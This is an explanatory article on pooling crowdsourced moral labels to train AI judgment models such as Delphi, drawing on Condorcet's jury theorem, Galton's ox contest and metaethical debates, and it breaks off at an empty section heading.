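# Learning moral judgment from many judges: when pooling cancels individual error and when it does not

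## How are moral labels from many people turned into training data?

Developers can teach an AI system to give moral verdicts much as they teach one to recognise spam, by showing it many examples with the answers attached. Each example pairs a short description of something a person did with a verdict such as "wrong" or "acceptable". The verdicts come from people, often crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Any of them may be careless, prejudiced or tired, so developers often collect several verdicts on the same case and merge them by a vote or an average. Developers hope that individual mistakes will cancel, and that a model trained on the merged verdicts will judge better than the typical person who supplied them.

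A *judge* is a person or AI model that gives a moral verdict on a case. An *annotator* or *labeler* is a judge whose verdict becomes training data. A *moral label* is a recorded verdict on a described case, which developers use to train or test a model.

### From five verdicts to one label

Suppose five annotators separately read a one-line case in which someone runs a blender at 5 a.m. Four pick "wrong" and one picks "acceptable". The developers count the votes, store "wrong" next to the text as the *majority label*, and discard the count. If all five had picked "wrong", the dataset would contain the same label, which is why some researchers prefer to keep the separate verdicts.

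To learn from a stored pair, the model reads the text and assigns a probability to each possible label, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the stored label more probable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) write out the objective they assume in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. For N pairs of a situation *s* and a label *j*, training maximises the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the pairs. Whether or not a stored label is right, its term in the sum is highest, at zero, when the model gives that label probability 1, and falls steeply as the probability nears 0.

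Real projects do use the five-annotator method, though less often than one might expect. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built one of their test sets this way. They took morally charged questions that the public had typed into an online demo and that were hard for their model, collected five verdicts on each, and used the majority verdict as the "gold" label, the answer that counts as correct. They also separated the cases on which all five annotators agreed from those on which they split.

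### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi is the best-known attempt to learn everyday morality from crowdsourced verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a language model with 11 billion parameters that responds to a description of an action with a verdict such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million examples, all from five older datasets.

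The largest dataset, Social Chemistry 101, collects rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Moral Stories builds on those rules with short narratives, and Social Bias Frames collects online posts that may demean a social group. ETHICS tests whether models can predict moral judgments, using scenarios that were expected to divide nobody and leaving out topics such as mercy killing. Scruples gathers community verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, along with pairs of actions for people to compare.

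| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | The judgment inside a rule of thumb, or a category attached to it |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Crowdworkers wrote one moral and one immoral action to order |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Annotators picked the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Annotators marked a post as offensive or lewd, or as neither |
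| ETHICS | 20,948 | A right-or-wrong label on a short scenario |

The Norm Bank takes over these judgments "as is", and neither Delphi paper describes a vote that produced them. Delphi's makers used a majority vote to score the model's answers, with three raters judging whether each sampled answer was plausible. Talat and colleagues instead describe the Norm Bank itself as the product of three annotations per item and a simple majority. In Moral Stories there was nothing to vote on, because the instruction to write an immoral action already set the label.

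The figure of 1.7 million also counts phrasings, several of which can come from one judgment. For example, a story in which Mike fails a test and goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags appears in six versions, as a statement and as a question, with and without his situation and his intention, all labeled "It's fine". Rules of thumb are also negated, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" yields "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" with the answer "no". Social Chemistry 101 supplies about 87% of the Norm Bank. Its 292,000 rules came from 137 workers, an average of more than 2,000 each. Of these workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. An enormous dataset can therefore come from a small number of people, and that number is what matters if pooling is supposed to cancel personal error.

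Delphi learned to predict its labels well, though its scores don't measure whether those labels were right. Jiang and colleagues state that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on unseen examples, but the results table in the 2021 preprint suggests that this figure measures approval by raters. It is the average of 91.2% and 94.3%, the shares of Delphi's free-form and yes/no answers that panels of three raters accepted, and a rater can accept an answer that she would not have given herself. Against the stored labels, Delphi scored 93.5% on free-form questions when the choice was between "bad" and "not bad", 80.4% when "up to the individual" counted as a third category, and 98.0% on the yes/no questions. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 66.1%, 40.6% and 50.0%, respectively. The 60.2% that both papers give for GPT-3 without examples is an average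 of label matches, so it is not quite comparable with Delphi's 92.8%.

The published paper adds two successors to Delphi. For the first, Delphi+, the team selected 78,131 questions from the public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked at least three annotators per question to correct Delphi's answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, which suggests that the training data kept separate answers instead of one voted label per question. All the annotators for a question saw the same machine answer first, so if seeing that answer pulls people toward it, their errors will be correlated. The second successor, a hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with hand-written rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It scored 3.7% higher than Delphi on the hard public questions and 2.0% lower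 on the Norm Bank.

### The forum behind the datasets

Much of this material comes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum with over 22 million subscribers where people describe a conflict they were part of and strangers judge it. Commenters can find the poster, the other side, everyone or no one at fault, or ask for more information. Talat and colleagues trace the datasets Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories wholly or substantially to this forum.

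Researchers who use the forum have typically reduced each thread to one label, either the majority verdict or that of the comment with the most upvotes. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead kept the share of people who gave each verdict. They had a language model rewrite 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 so that they no longer sounded like the forum, then discarded every post the model still recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. They then asked ten language models for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the shares of "acceptable". For the best single models, the average gap was 25 percentage points, rising to about 34 on the most divisive dilemmas. The models came close to people mainly where people agreed with one another, which a dataset of majority labels alone could not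 have shown.

### Galton's ox

The idea that a crowd can outdo its members goes back to "Vox Populi", a short article that the British scientist Francis Galton published in *Nature* in 1907. It described a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Among the 787 legible tickets Galton obtained, the median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was off by 9 pounds, or less than 1%. Many individual guesses were much further off, with half falling below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds. Galton chose the median because a majority of the entrants would have voted down any other figure as too high or too low.

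The crowd's median guess was much closer to the true weight than the typical entrant's guess, but the percentiles Galton printed imply that about one entrant in ten came even closer.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, liken their approach to a procedure for ethics that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A theorist would put many cases to many people and look for patterns in their answers, so that, as Jiang and colleagues put it, personal idiosyncrasies and biases would drop out. Rawls never carried out the procedure, and by 1971 he had amended it, arguing that principles of justice must also correct what people happen to think. Jiang and colleagues accept the amendment and write that a model that generalises from crowdsourced morality remains open to the prejudices that crowdworkers share.

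Galton could also check the guesses against a measured weight. Whether moral questions allow a comparable check is a separate dispute, but his case still shows what we have to distinguish in the moral one.

### Four parts of a verdict

Imagine that each annotator privately scores how bad an action is, and answers "wrong" when the score passes some cutoff. One person's score on one case, on one occasion, then breaks down as

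*x* = *r* + *s* + *p* + *o*

The first part, *r*, is the score that the *reference standard* would give. The reference standard is whatever a verdict must match to count as correct. For the ox it was the scales, and for a moral case it might be the view of a well-informed panel, a majority label, or a written charter. Jiang and colleagues used a charter in one test, turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 8,094 statements about particular groups and counting every rejection as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3% of them and Delphi+ on 0.7%.

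The second part, *s*, is *shared error*, which most judges make in the same direction on the same cases. If all five annotators of the blender case live in detached houses, they may all underestimate how much a blender disturbs a neighbour through thin walls. Delphi's answer that eating with the left hand is "normal" in India looks like a shared error, because a whole pool of American annotators could make it.

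The next component, *p*, is error particular to the person, as when an annotator with a newborn baby condemns every noise. The last, *o*, is error particular to the occasion, as when the same annotator, on her two-hundredth case of the evening, reads "5 a.m." as "5 p.m.". Together, *p* and *o* make up *idiosyncratic error*, which tends to cancel when many people's labels are pooled.

A calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose the shared error is 1 unit, and the personal and occasion errors are all independent, with means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The expected squared distance of one verdict from the reference standard is then 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. Averaging the scores of five people reduces this to 1 + (4 + 1)/5 = 2. With a hundred people it is 1.05, and it can't fall below 1 however many people are added. Averaging a hundred answers from one person gives 1 + 4 + 0.01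 = 5.01, because repetition reduces only the occasion error.

Annotators usually give a verdict rather than a score, and the mathematics of votes differs from that of averages. Still, if a panel has an odd number of members who share a cutoff, the majority votes "wrong" exactly when the median score is above that cutoff, so a majority vote is a coarse version of the median Galton took of the guesses on his tickets. For votes, a judge's skill is measured by *competence*, the probability that the judge's verdict matches the reference standard. Judges' errors have *independence* if knowing whether one judge errs on a case doesn't help predict whether another does. Annotators who share a background, or who have all just read the same machine answer, may well not meet this condition. The *effective number of judges* measures how much correlated errors weaken a panel. It is the number of independent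 judges who would provide as much information as the actual panel.

Developers can also try to improve on equal votes with *reliability weighting*, which gives judges who appear more accurate more influence on the pooled verdict. This requires estimating each judge's accuracy, often partly from the judge's own confidence, so *calibration* matters. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often the judged statements turn out to be true. For example, a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure is right four times in five.

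### Better than whom?

When does the majority label from a group of labelers, or a model trained on majority labels, match a reference standard more often than the *typical labeler* does? The typical labeler is an annotator of average competence in that group.

Beating the best labeler in the group is harder, as the ox contest shows, and requires separate evidence. Matching the majority is different because it can be checked using only the labels. A model that matches the majority perfectly also repeats every error the majority makes.

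Suppose annotators judge 100 yes-or-no cases. The typical labeler is right on 75, the best labeler on 90, and the majority label on 80. A model agrees with the majority label on 93. If the majority was right on all seven cases where they differ, the model is right on 73, fewer than the typical labeler. If the majority was wrong on all seven, the model is right on 87, more than the typical labeler but fewer than the best. So 93% agreement doesn't establish whether the model is better or worse than the typical labeler. Delphi's 93.5% also measures agreement with stored labels, and no one has published how accurate the people who wrote those labels were.

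## When is a majority more reliable than its members?

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Under the conditions he assumed, a majority is right more often than any one of its members, and the majority of a very large group is almost always right. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is the mathematical basis for hoping that a vote among annotators will correct their individual mistakes. But the conditions are strict, and moral annotators meet some of them better than others.

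### Condorcet's theorem

The judges face two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each judge picks exactly one option. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists this as a separate premise, so the theorem does not cover an annotator who skips a case. All judges have the same competence, *p*, which is greater than one half. (From here on, *p* means competence, not the personal error in the earlier formula.) The judges' errors are independent.

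Let *n* be an odd number of judges, so that ties can't happen. The majority is right when at least (*n* + 1)/2 judges are right. Any one pattern with *k* right judges has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are *C*(*n*, *k*) such patterns, one for each way of choosing *k* judges out of *n*. Adding up the winning patterns gives the reliability of the majority:

*P*ₙ = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

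If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Their majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain over 0.6 that grows with larger panels.

| Competence of each judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.02 |
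| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.966 | above 0.99 |

The theorem states that when competence is above one half, the majority's reliability grows with the size of the panel and tends to 1. When competence is below one half, the majority's reliability falls as the panel grows and tends to 0. For example, a single judge with competence 0.4 is right on 40% of cases, but the majority of 101 such judges is right on about 2%.

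The law of large numbers explains why reliability tends to 1. Independent verdicts behave like tosses of a coin that is biased toward the truth, so the share of correct verdicts in a large panel settles near *p*. If *p* is 0.6, that share will almost never fall as low as one half. Even a tiny bias is enough if the panel is large. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters with competence 0.51 would reach the right majority with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since real electorates are far from infallible.

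Mathematicians of Condorcet's day already knew the law of large numbers, so his new contribution, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), was the claim that reliability grows with the panel. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) and Dietrich and Spiekermann both prove this by adding two judges at a time. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing panel is split by a single vote. They rescue a narrow wrong majority if both new judges are right, and they spoil a narrow right majority if both are wrong. Writing *m* for (*n* + 1)/2, the difference between these two probabilities comes to

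*P*ₙ₊₂ − *P*ₙ = (2*p* − 1) × *C*(*n*, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ

which is positive whenever *p* lies between one half and 1, and negative when it lies between 0 and one half. With *p* = 0.6, going from one judge to three adds 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, and going from three to five adds about 0.035. Each extra pair helps less than the pair before it, and five judges with competence 0.6 are still wrong on almost a third of cases.

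All these figures average over every vote a panel might cast. The reliability of a particular vote also depends on its margin, which the majority label alone does not record. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by *d* votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ). Fourteen judges with competence 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. For five annotators with competence 0.6, a 5–0 vote is right 88% of the time, a 4–1 vote 77%, and a 3–2 vote 60%, which is no better than asking one annotator.

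### Judges of unequal skill

Real annotators differ in competence. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) proves that the majority's reliability still approaches certainty as judges are added, provided that their average competence tends to a limit above one half. This holds even if many of the judges are worse than chance.

When judges differ in competence, adding more of them does not always make the majority more reliable. Suppose one judge of competence 0.9 is joined by two of competence 0.6. The majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, which is worse than the first judge alone. It would take about forty independent judges of competence 0.6 to match that judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority's reliability can even fall toward one half if the competence of new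 members falls toward one half quickly enough.

Still, the panel's average competence is 0.7, so its majority beats the typical labeler. It also slightly beats the majority of three judges with competence 0.7 each, which is right with probability 0.784. *More, better or different?* (2024) presents this as a general advantage of mixed panels over uniform ones with the same size and average competence. In its extreme example, the judges have competences of 1, 1 and 0.1, which also average 0.7. The two perfect judges always form a majority, so this panel never errs.

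A majority's advantage over its average member can disappear when the judges' average competence is too close to one half. For example, three judges with competences of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.53, but their majority is right with probability only 0.51. For three judges, an average of at least two thirds guarantees the advantage.

A few well-informed judges can make a large panel reliable even when the rest are guessing. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes this "miracle of aggregation", in which guesses that are equally likely to be right or wrong cancel out and the informed minority decides the vote. If 90 of 101 judges toss coins and the other 11 are always right, the majority is right about 88% of the time. This result depends on the 90 guessing at random. If they lean toward the same wrong answer, they can outvote the 11.

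Developers usually don't add annotators in order from best to worst. If each case goes to a random handful from a large pool, each panel member's expected competence is the pool's average for that case, so Condorcet's assumption of equal competence is close to true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar way to restore the result that larger electorates are more reliable. But random assignment doesn't raise the average, so when the whole pool is bad at some kind of case, a larger panel will do worse.

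### More than two options, and ratings

Judges often choose among more than two moral labels. The Delphi team, for example, scored some answers as "bad", "not bad" or "up to the individual". Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, report a generalisation by Christian List and Robert Goodin for votes in which the most popular option wins. If each judge is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the group's reliability again tends to certainty as the number of judges grows, even if each judge's chance of being correct is one half or less.

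Suppose the correct label for an action is "bad", and each annotator picks it with probability 0.4 and each of the two other labels with probability 0.3. Three annotators, with ties broken at random, find the correct label with probability 0.424, and a large enough panel almost always finds it. If the developers merge the other two labels into "not bad", each annotator picks the wrong label with probability 0.6, and a large panel almost always gets the case wrong, even though no annotator's opinion has changed. The choice of labels can therefore determine whether pooling helps, and it deserves as much care as the choice of annotators.

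*Voting in Search of the Public Good* instead handles several options through a series of two-way votes, like those on amendments to a bill. The ordinary theorem can then apply at each step, but average competence must again be above one half in each comparison.

When annotators give numbers, such as ratings from 0 to 10 of how bad an act is, developers can average them. If the ratings have independent errors, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean converges to the correct rating as more ratings are added. The last condition rules out shared error, which averaging does not remove.

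With a fixed set of grades, the median can be correct even when judges are somewhat biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by Michael Morreau, who defines a judge's bias as the difference between the chance of grading too high and the chance of grading too low. For independent judges who share the same probabilities, the median converges to the correct grade if this bias is smaller than the chance of giving the correct grade. A judge who grades correctly 30% of the time, too high 45% and too low 25% has a bias of 20 points, so the median grade from many such judges will be correct. The condition is harder to meet at the ends of the scale. If an act deserves the worst possible grade, judges can err only by being too lenient, so more than half must pick that grade.

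### What independence requires

Independent judges can agree very often. Two judges who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and whose errors are unconnected, give the same verdict on 82% of them. They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. High agreement between annotators is therefore no evidence against independence. Finding that both judges are wrong on more than 1% of cases would be evidence against it.

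Keeping judges apart does not make them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks several economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to one another. The economists still read the same bank reports and use the same theories. If the reports make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. Shared conditions unrelated to the evidence, such as weather that gives everyone a headache, can also correlate their errors.

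Annotators' errors can be connected partly because their accuracy depends on the correct answer. Suppose annotators recognise wrong acts with probability 0.9 but acceptable acts with probability only 0.6, and that both kinds of act are equally common. Each annotator is then right on 75% of cases. If their errors were unconnected, two annotators would both be right on 56.25% of cases, but here they are both right on (0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 58.5%. One annotator's mistake suggests that the act was acceptable, which makes a second mistake more likely. This connection disappears if we look only at wrong acts or only at acceptable ones.

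The same method works for other influences. Dietrich separates the private causes of a verdict, such as one judge's bad night's sleep, from the common causes, such as evidence that all the judges see or the temperature of the room. He and Spiekermann then apply the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events don't affect each other, any statistical connection between them comes from common causes and vanishes once those causes are held fixed. The defensible form of independence is therefore that, once we fix the correct answer and everything that influences all the judges, knowing that one judge erred doesn't help us predict whether another did.

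Ignoring common causes can lead to a large overestimate of a majority's accuracy. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a majority vote among three automatic classifiers of speakers in city council meetings, a task with no moral content. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. With independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94.3% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best classifier. All three ran on the same underlying AI model, and only 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. The paper calls the result consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak correlation, which seems generous given that most of the gain expected from independent errors did not occur.

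### The tension between independence and competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that fixing all the common causes does not save the theorem, because it restores independence but undermines competence. A judge may well be right on most criminal cases overall. But fixing the common causes means considering one kind of case, with its particular evidence, and on some kinds the judge is usually wrong. Dietrich gives the example of an innocent defendant who cries out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. Given that evidence, the judges' remaining errors may be independent, but each judge will probably convict.

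| What is held fixed | Are independent errors plausible? | Is competence above one half plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The correct answer | No | Yes |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Yes | No |

The table follows Dietrich and Spiekermann, who add that the "yes" entries for competence apply to groups of similar skill. Each premise is plausible in at least one row, but the two are never plausible in the same row. They are logically compatible, and both would hold if no kind of case misled the judges, but real sets of cases rarely meet that condition.

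Dietrich and Spiekermann give a simple example of how pooling can go wrong. Half of all cases are easy and half are difficult, and each judge is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single judge is therefore right 74% of the time. A large enough panel is almost always right on the easy cases and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so its reliability falls toward 50%. The fall is slow because 0.49 is close to one half. A panel of five is right about 74% of the time, a panel of 101 about 71%, and a panel of 10,001 about 51%. At the sizes developers can afford, pooling in this example does little damage but brings no real benefit.

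Dietrich argues that we usually can't check whether the judges are competent on the case at hand. We may see that the evidence points strongly toward guilt, and so predict that nearly everyone will convict. But whether this makes the judges very competent or very incompetent depends on whether the defendant is guilty, which is the question the vote was supposed to settle.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own solution is to keep the fixed common causes and assume only that judges find cases easy more often than difficult, in a sense they define precisely. Larger panels are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but the share of easy cases caps their reliability.

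### What the premises would mean for moral annotators

A vote between "wrong" and "acceptable" can be correct or mistaken only if there is a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. If developers define the correct verdict as whatever the majority picks, the majority is right by definition and the theorem adds nothing. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, but the theorem doesn't require an objective moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society had already constructed would be enough. Annotators must also be answering the same question. If one takes "wrong" to mean rude and another takes it to mean forbidden, they can disagree without either being mistaken.

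For a majority vote to improve accuracy on both wrong and acceptable acts, annotators must be right more than half the time on each kind. Suppose annotators are stern, and recognise 95% of wrong acts but only 40% of acceptable ones. If 70% of the acts in a dataset are wrong, each annotator is right on 78.5% of cases. If five of them vote and their errors are otherwise independent, overall accuracy rises to 79.4%, but accuracy on acceptable acts falls from 40% to 32%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would see a small improvement, while the trained model would learn to condemn more acceptable acts than a single annotator would.

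Dietrich offers a reason to expect competence above one half across a broad class of cases. People who noticed that they were wrong more often than right could do better by reversing all their verdicts. This argument is weaker for moral annotators than for forecasters because it depends on people noticing their errors. An economist who failed to predict a recession finds out when it arrives, but moral annotators rarely get such a signal, because no later event reveals whether it was wrong to run a blender at 5 a.m.

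Having annotators work alone stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't make their judgments independent, because they still read the same description and instructions and often grew up with similar customs. Holding these shared influences constant may leave only unconnected slips, such as a misread word, but it also reveals the cases where a misleading detail or a shared custom pushes each annotator's competence below one half. On those cases, a majority of five is less reliable than a single annotator, and a majority of fifty is less reliable still. Adding annotators from the same pool can't correct such a label, but a clearer description might, as might judges whom the detail or custom doesn't mislead.

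## What would a correct moral verdict be?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct before anyone votes. Philosophers disagree about what could make a moral answer correct, and some doubt that anything does. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, argues that democracies deal mostly with questions that can't plausibly have true or false answers. If moral questions don't have them either, a majority label records what people think, but it can't be more accurate than one person's verdict.

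The political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann are more hopeful. In their book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), they describe three accounts of moral correctness and are inclined to think that any of them would let the theorem apply to politics.

### Realism, conventionalism and majoritarianism

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral facts, and that they hold regardless of what anyone believes or wants. On this view, if sex discrimination is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. Even a unanimous panel of annotators can therefore be mistaken.

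According to *moral conventionalism*, communities create their own moral norms, and a verdict is correct if it follows from the norms that the community's members generally endorse on reflection. Eating with the left hand can then be rude in India but not in the United States, and an American can be wrong about whether it is rude in India.

*Moral majoritarianism* is meant for communities whose members hold different values. Under it, the correct decision for such a community is the one that is correct from the majority's point of view, within limits that protect minorities. Letting the panel decide is different, because five annotators can easily fail to match a whole country's majority.

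Suppose 70% of a town's residents think it wrong for two men to marry, and a panel of five residents votes 3–2 that it is acceptable. A majoritarian would say the panel's label is mistaken, unless the limits protecting minorities rule out the town's view. A conventionalist might say 70% is too few to establish a norm, so the town has no correct answer yet. A realist would say the town's opinion doesn't settle the matter and the panel may be right.

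### Schamberger's dilemma

In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, Schamberger (2023) argues that none of these accounts supports using jury theorems to defend democracy. If realism is true, he doubts that voters are competent. If either of the other accounts is true, he doubts that they are both competent and sincere. A sincere voter votes for the option she believes is correct. He mainly has members of parliament in mind.

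His argument about realism starts from disagreement between countries. Realists usually hold that moral facts are the same in every country and don't change from year to year. If the 600 members of a parliament voted independently, each with only a 0.55 chance of being right, their majority would find the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Different parliaments should therefore reach the same decisions on the same moral questions. But some have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and policies often reverse after elections, so at least one of the theorem's premises must be false.

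A realist could reply that the correct policy depends on local circumstances. For example, a rich country with a stagnant economy may be right to raise public spending, while a heavily indebted one would be wrong to. Schamberger accepts this for some economic policies, but not for abortion or capital punishment. He asks us to imagine that the members of the British parliament and the US Congress live in each other's countries, decide to stay, and then swap seats. He expects that the British in Congress would spend more on health care, cut the military budget and shorten most prison sentences, although America's circumstances had not changed. That seems likely, but it is a conjecture.

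Another possibility is that democracies are young and will converge in time. Same-sex marriage fits this pattern, but Schamberger sees little convergence on welfare spending or market regulation. He also points out that convergence need not be progress. Many Western states have recently agreed on tighter limits on immigration and asylum, which he thinks most political philosophers would reject.

Competence is much easier to achieve under conventionalism or majoritarianism, because politicians can read opinion polls and usually know their community's norms. But while some vote as their constituents wish, many follow their conscience, the national interest or their party instead. A politician who votes her conscience matches public opinion only by coincidence, so her vote is weak evidence of what the public wants. Schamberger adds that both accounts leave little room for criticism. If most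 people in a country want a ban on same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to call the ban correct, even if she dislikes it.

### Does the dilemma apply to annotators?

The argument from disagreement shows that some premise fails, but that premise need not be competence. Suppose local newspapers and traditions give the members of each parliament a competence of 0.8 on three quarters of issues and 0.3 on the rest, and the misleading issues vary independently from country to country. Average competence is then 0.675. A large parliament gets almost all the misleading issues wrong and almost all the others right, so it is right about 75% of the time. Two such parliaments disagree on about 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of issues.

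In this example, voters are competent on average and their majority does better than they do, but they don't judge independently, so parliaments often contradict each other. Such disagreement is good evidence against the claim that majorities are nearly infallible, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a majority does better than its average member. Parliaments also spend most of their time on contested questions and rarely vote on settled ones, such as whether to bring back slavery, so their recorded votes understate how much they agree.

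The problem of mixed motives is less serious for annotators, who have no seat or party to protect. Developers can also tell them whether to give their own view ("Is this wrong?") or report on other people's ("Would most people in your country call this wrong?"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question rather than the lack of a correct answer. Instructions that leave annotators to choose between these two questions would create the same problem in a dataset.

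The theorem's premises can be guaranteed if the correct verdict is defined as whatever most people in a population think, and developers draw annotators at random from that population and ask for their own views. If 60% of the population calls an act wrong, each annotator matches the majority with probability 0.6, and random selection makes the matches independent, so the majority of a large panel almost always agrees with the majority of the population. This is an opinion poll, so pooling reduces only sampling error, and by definition it can't reveal a mistake that most of the population makes. A self-selected group of crowdworkers isn't a random sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

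Developers can therefore still pool moral labels despite Schamberger's dilemma, but they have to choose between a majoritarian and a realist standard of correctness. Those who adopt a majoritarian standard can show that their annotators are competent, but can never say that the public is wrong. Realists can say that the public is wrong, but they have no simple way to show that annotators are competent.

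### The ox and the status quo

Talat and colleagues raise a related objection to Delphi. They argue that moral questions, unlike the question of how much Galton's ox weighed, have no single verifiable answer, so treating the two alike is a category error. Training a model to pass judgment using the average verdict treats that average as correct, even though it often reflects only the majority view or the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn the prejudice.

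The Roma example doesn't fit well with the claim that morality isn't something a crowd can get right. If most people are mistaken about Roma, there must be some standard by which they are mistaken. The stronger objection is that there may be a correct answer, but no measurement will reveal that the crowd has missed it. When most judges share the prejudice, Condorcet's theorem applies in reverse, and larger panels are more likely to choose the prejudiced label.

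Talat and colleagues also make an objection that doesn't depend on whether moral truth exists. Views on slavery and homosexuality changed because people challenged what most others accepted. An average of today's verdicts contains the results of past debates but gives people no way to continue them, because they can't question it or ask for its reasons. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". A developer can retrain the model when opinion shifts, but people who disagree with the model still have no part in the decision.

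In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues discuss possible counterarguments, including whether objectively true ethical judgments exist and whether a model that produces judgments reinforces norms. They present Delphi as *descriptive*, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an action rather than establishing what is right. Talat and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that a user who gets the answer "it's wrong" is being told what not to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended.

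Jiang and colleagues also rely on Rawls's later view that principles of justice can overrule common moral opinion, and they offer Delphi only as a source of that opinion. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the majority label is not the final standard of correctness and that someone still has to choose the principles.

The two groups also disagree about whether anyone should build such models. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI systems already make morally loaded decisions, such as which job applicants to reject, too quickly and widely for regulation and human supervision to catch every harm. Talat and colleagues compare AI safety to seat belts, which protect passengers without understanding ethics.

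### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Near-unanimous agreement on a moral verdict doesn't show that the verdict is right. Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund have proposed using the size of a majority to estimate its members' average competence, meaning their chance of judging correctly. But as Williams (2025) explains in *Does this democracy work?*, a 98% majority suggests an average competence of either 0.98 or 0.02, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which. Goodin and Estlund presume that people are competent until there is evidence that they aren't, and they suspect that such a lopsided vote means people weren't judging independently.

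Disagreement between two panels is more informative than agreement in one respect, because it narrows the range of their possible average accuracy. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 30% of cases, their average accuracy must therefore be between 15% and 85%. If they never disagree, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct verdict when people reach it from different starting points, because they share fewer influences that could have misled them all.

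We need correct verdicts to test whether judges are competent, but we need competent judges to find the correct verdicts. Williams compares this problem to one that early chemists faced. They needed to know the temperature of the water to check a thermometer, but they needed an accurate thermometer to know the temperature.

One way out is to define the instrument as accurate, as developers do when they treat a majority label as "gold" without further argument. Another is to check it against fixed points, such as the boiling point of water for a thermometer. Estlund suggests using disasters that everyone should want to avoid, including famine and genocide, and a test made only of clear-cut moral scenarios works in much the same way. Williams objects that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that a thermometer can be right at the boiling point and wrong everywhere else.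 Similarly, annotators who all condemn murder may still judge a dispute between neighbours poorly.

Williams prefers a third approach, in which researchers use several imperfect checks and correct each against the others. Chemists, for example, began with the feeling of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and later used better instruments to discover that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature.

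### Five standards that researchers can measure

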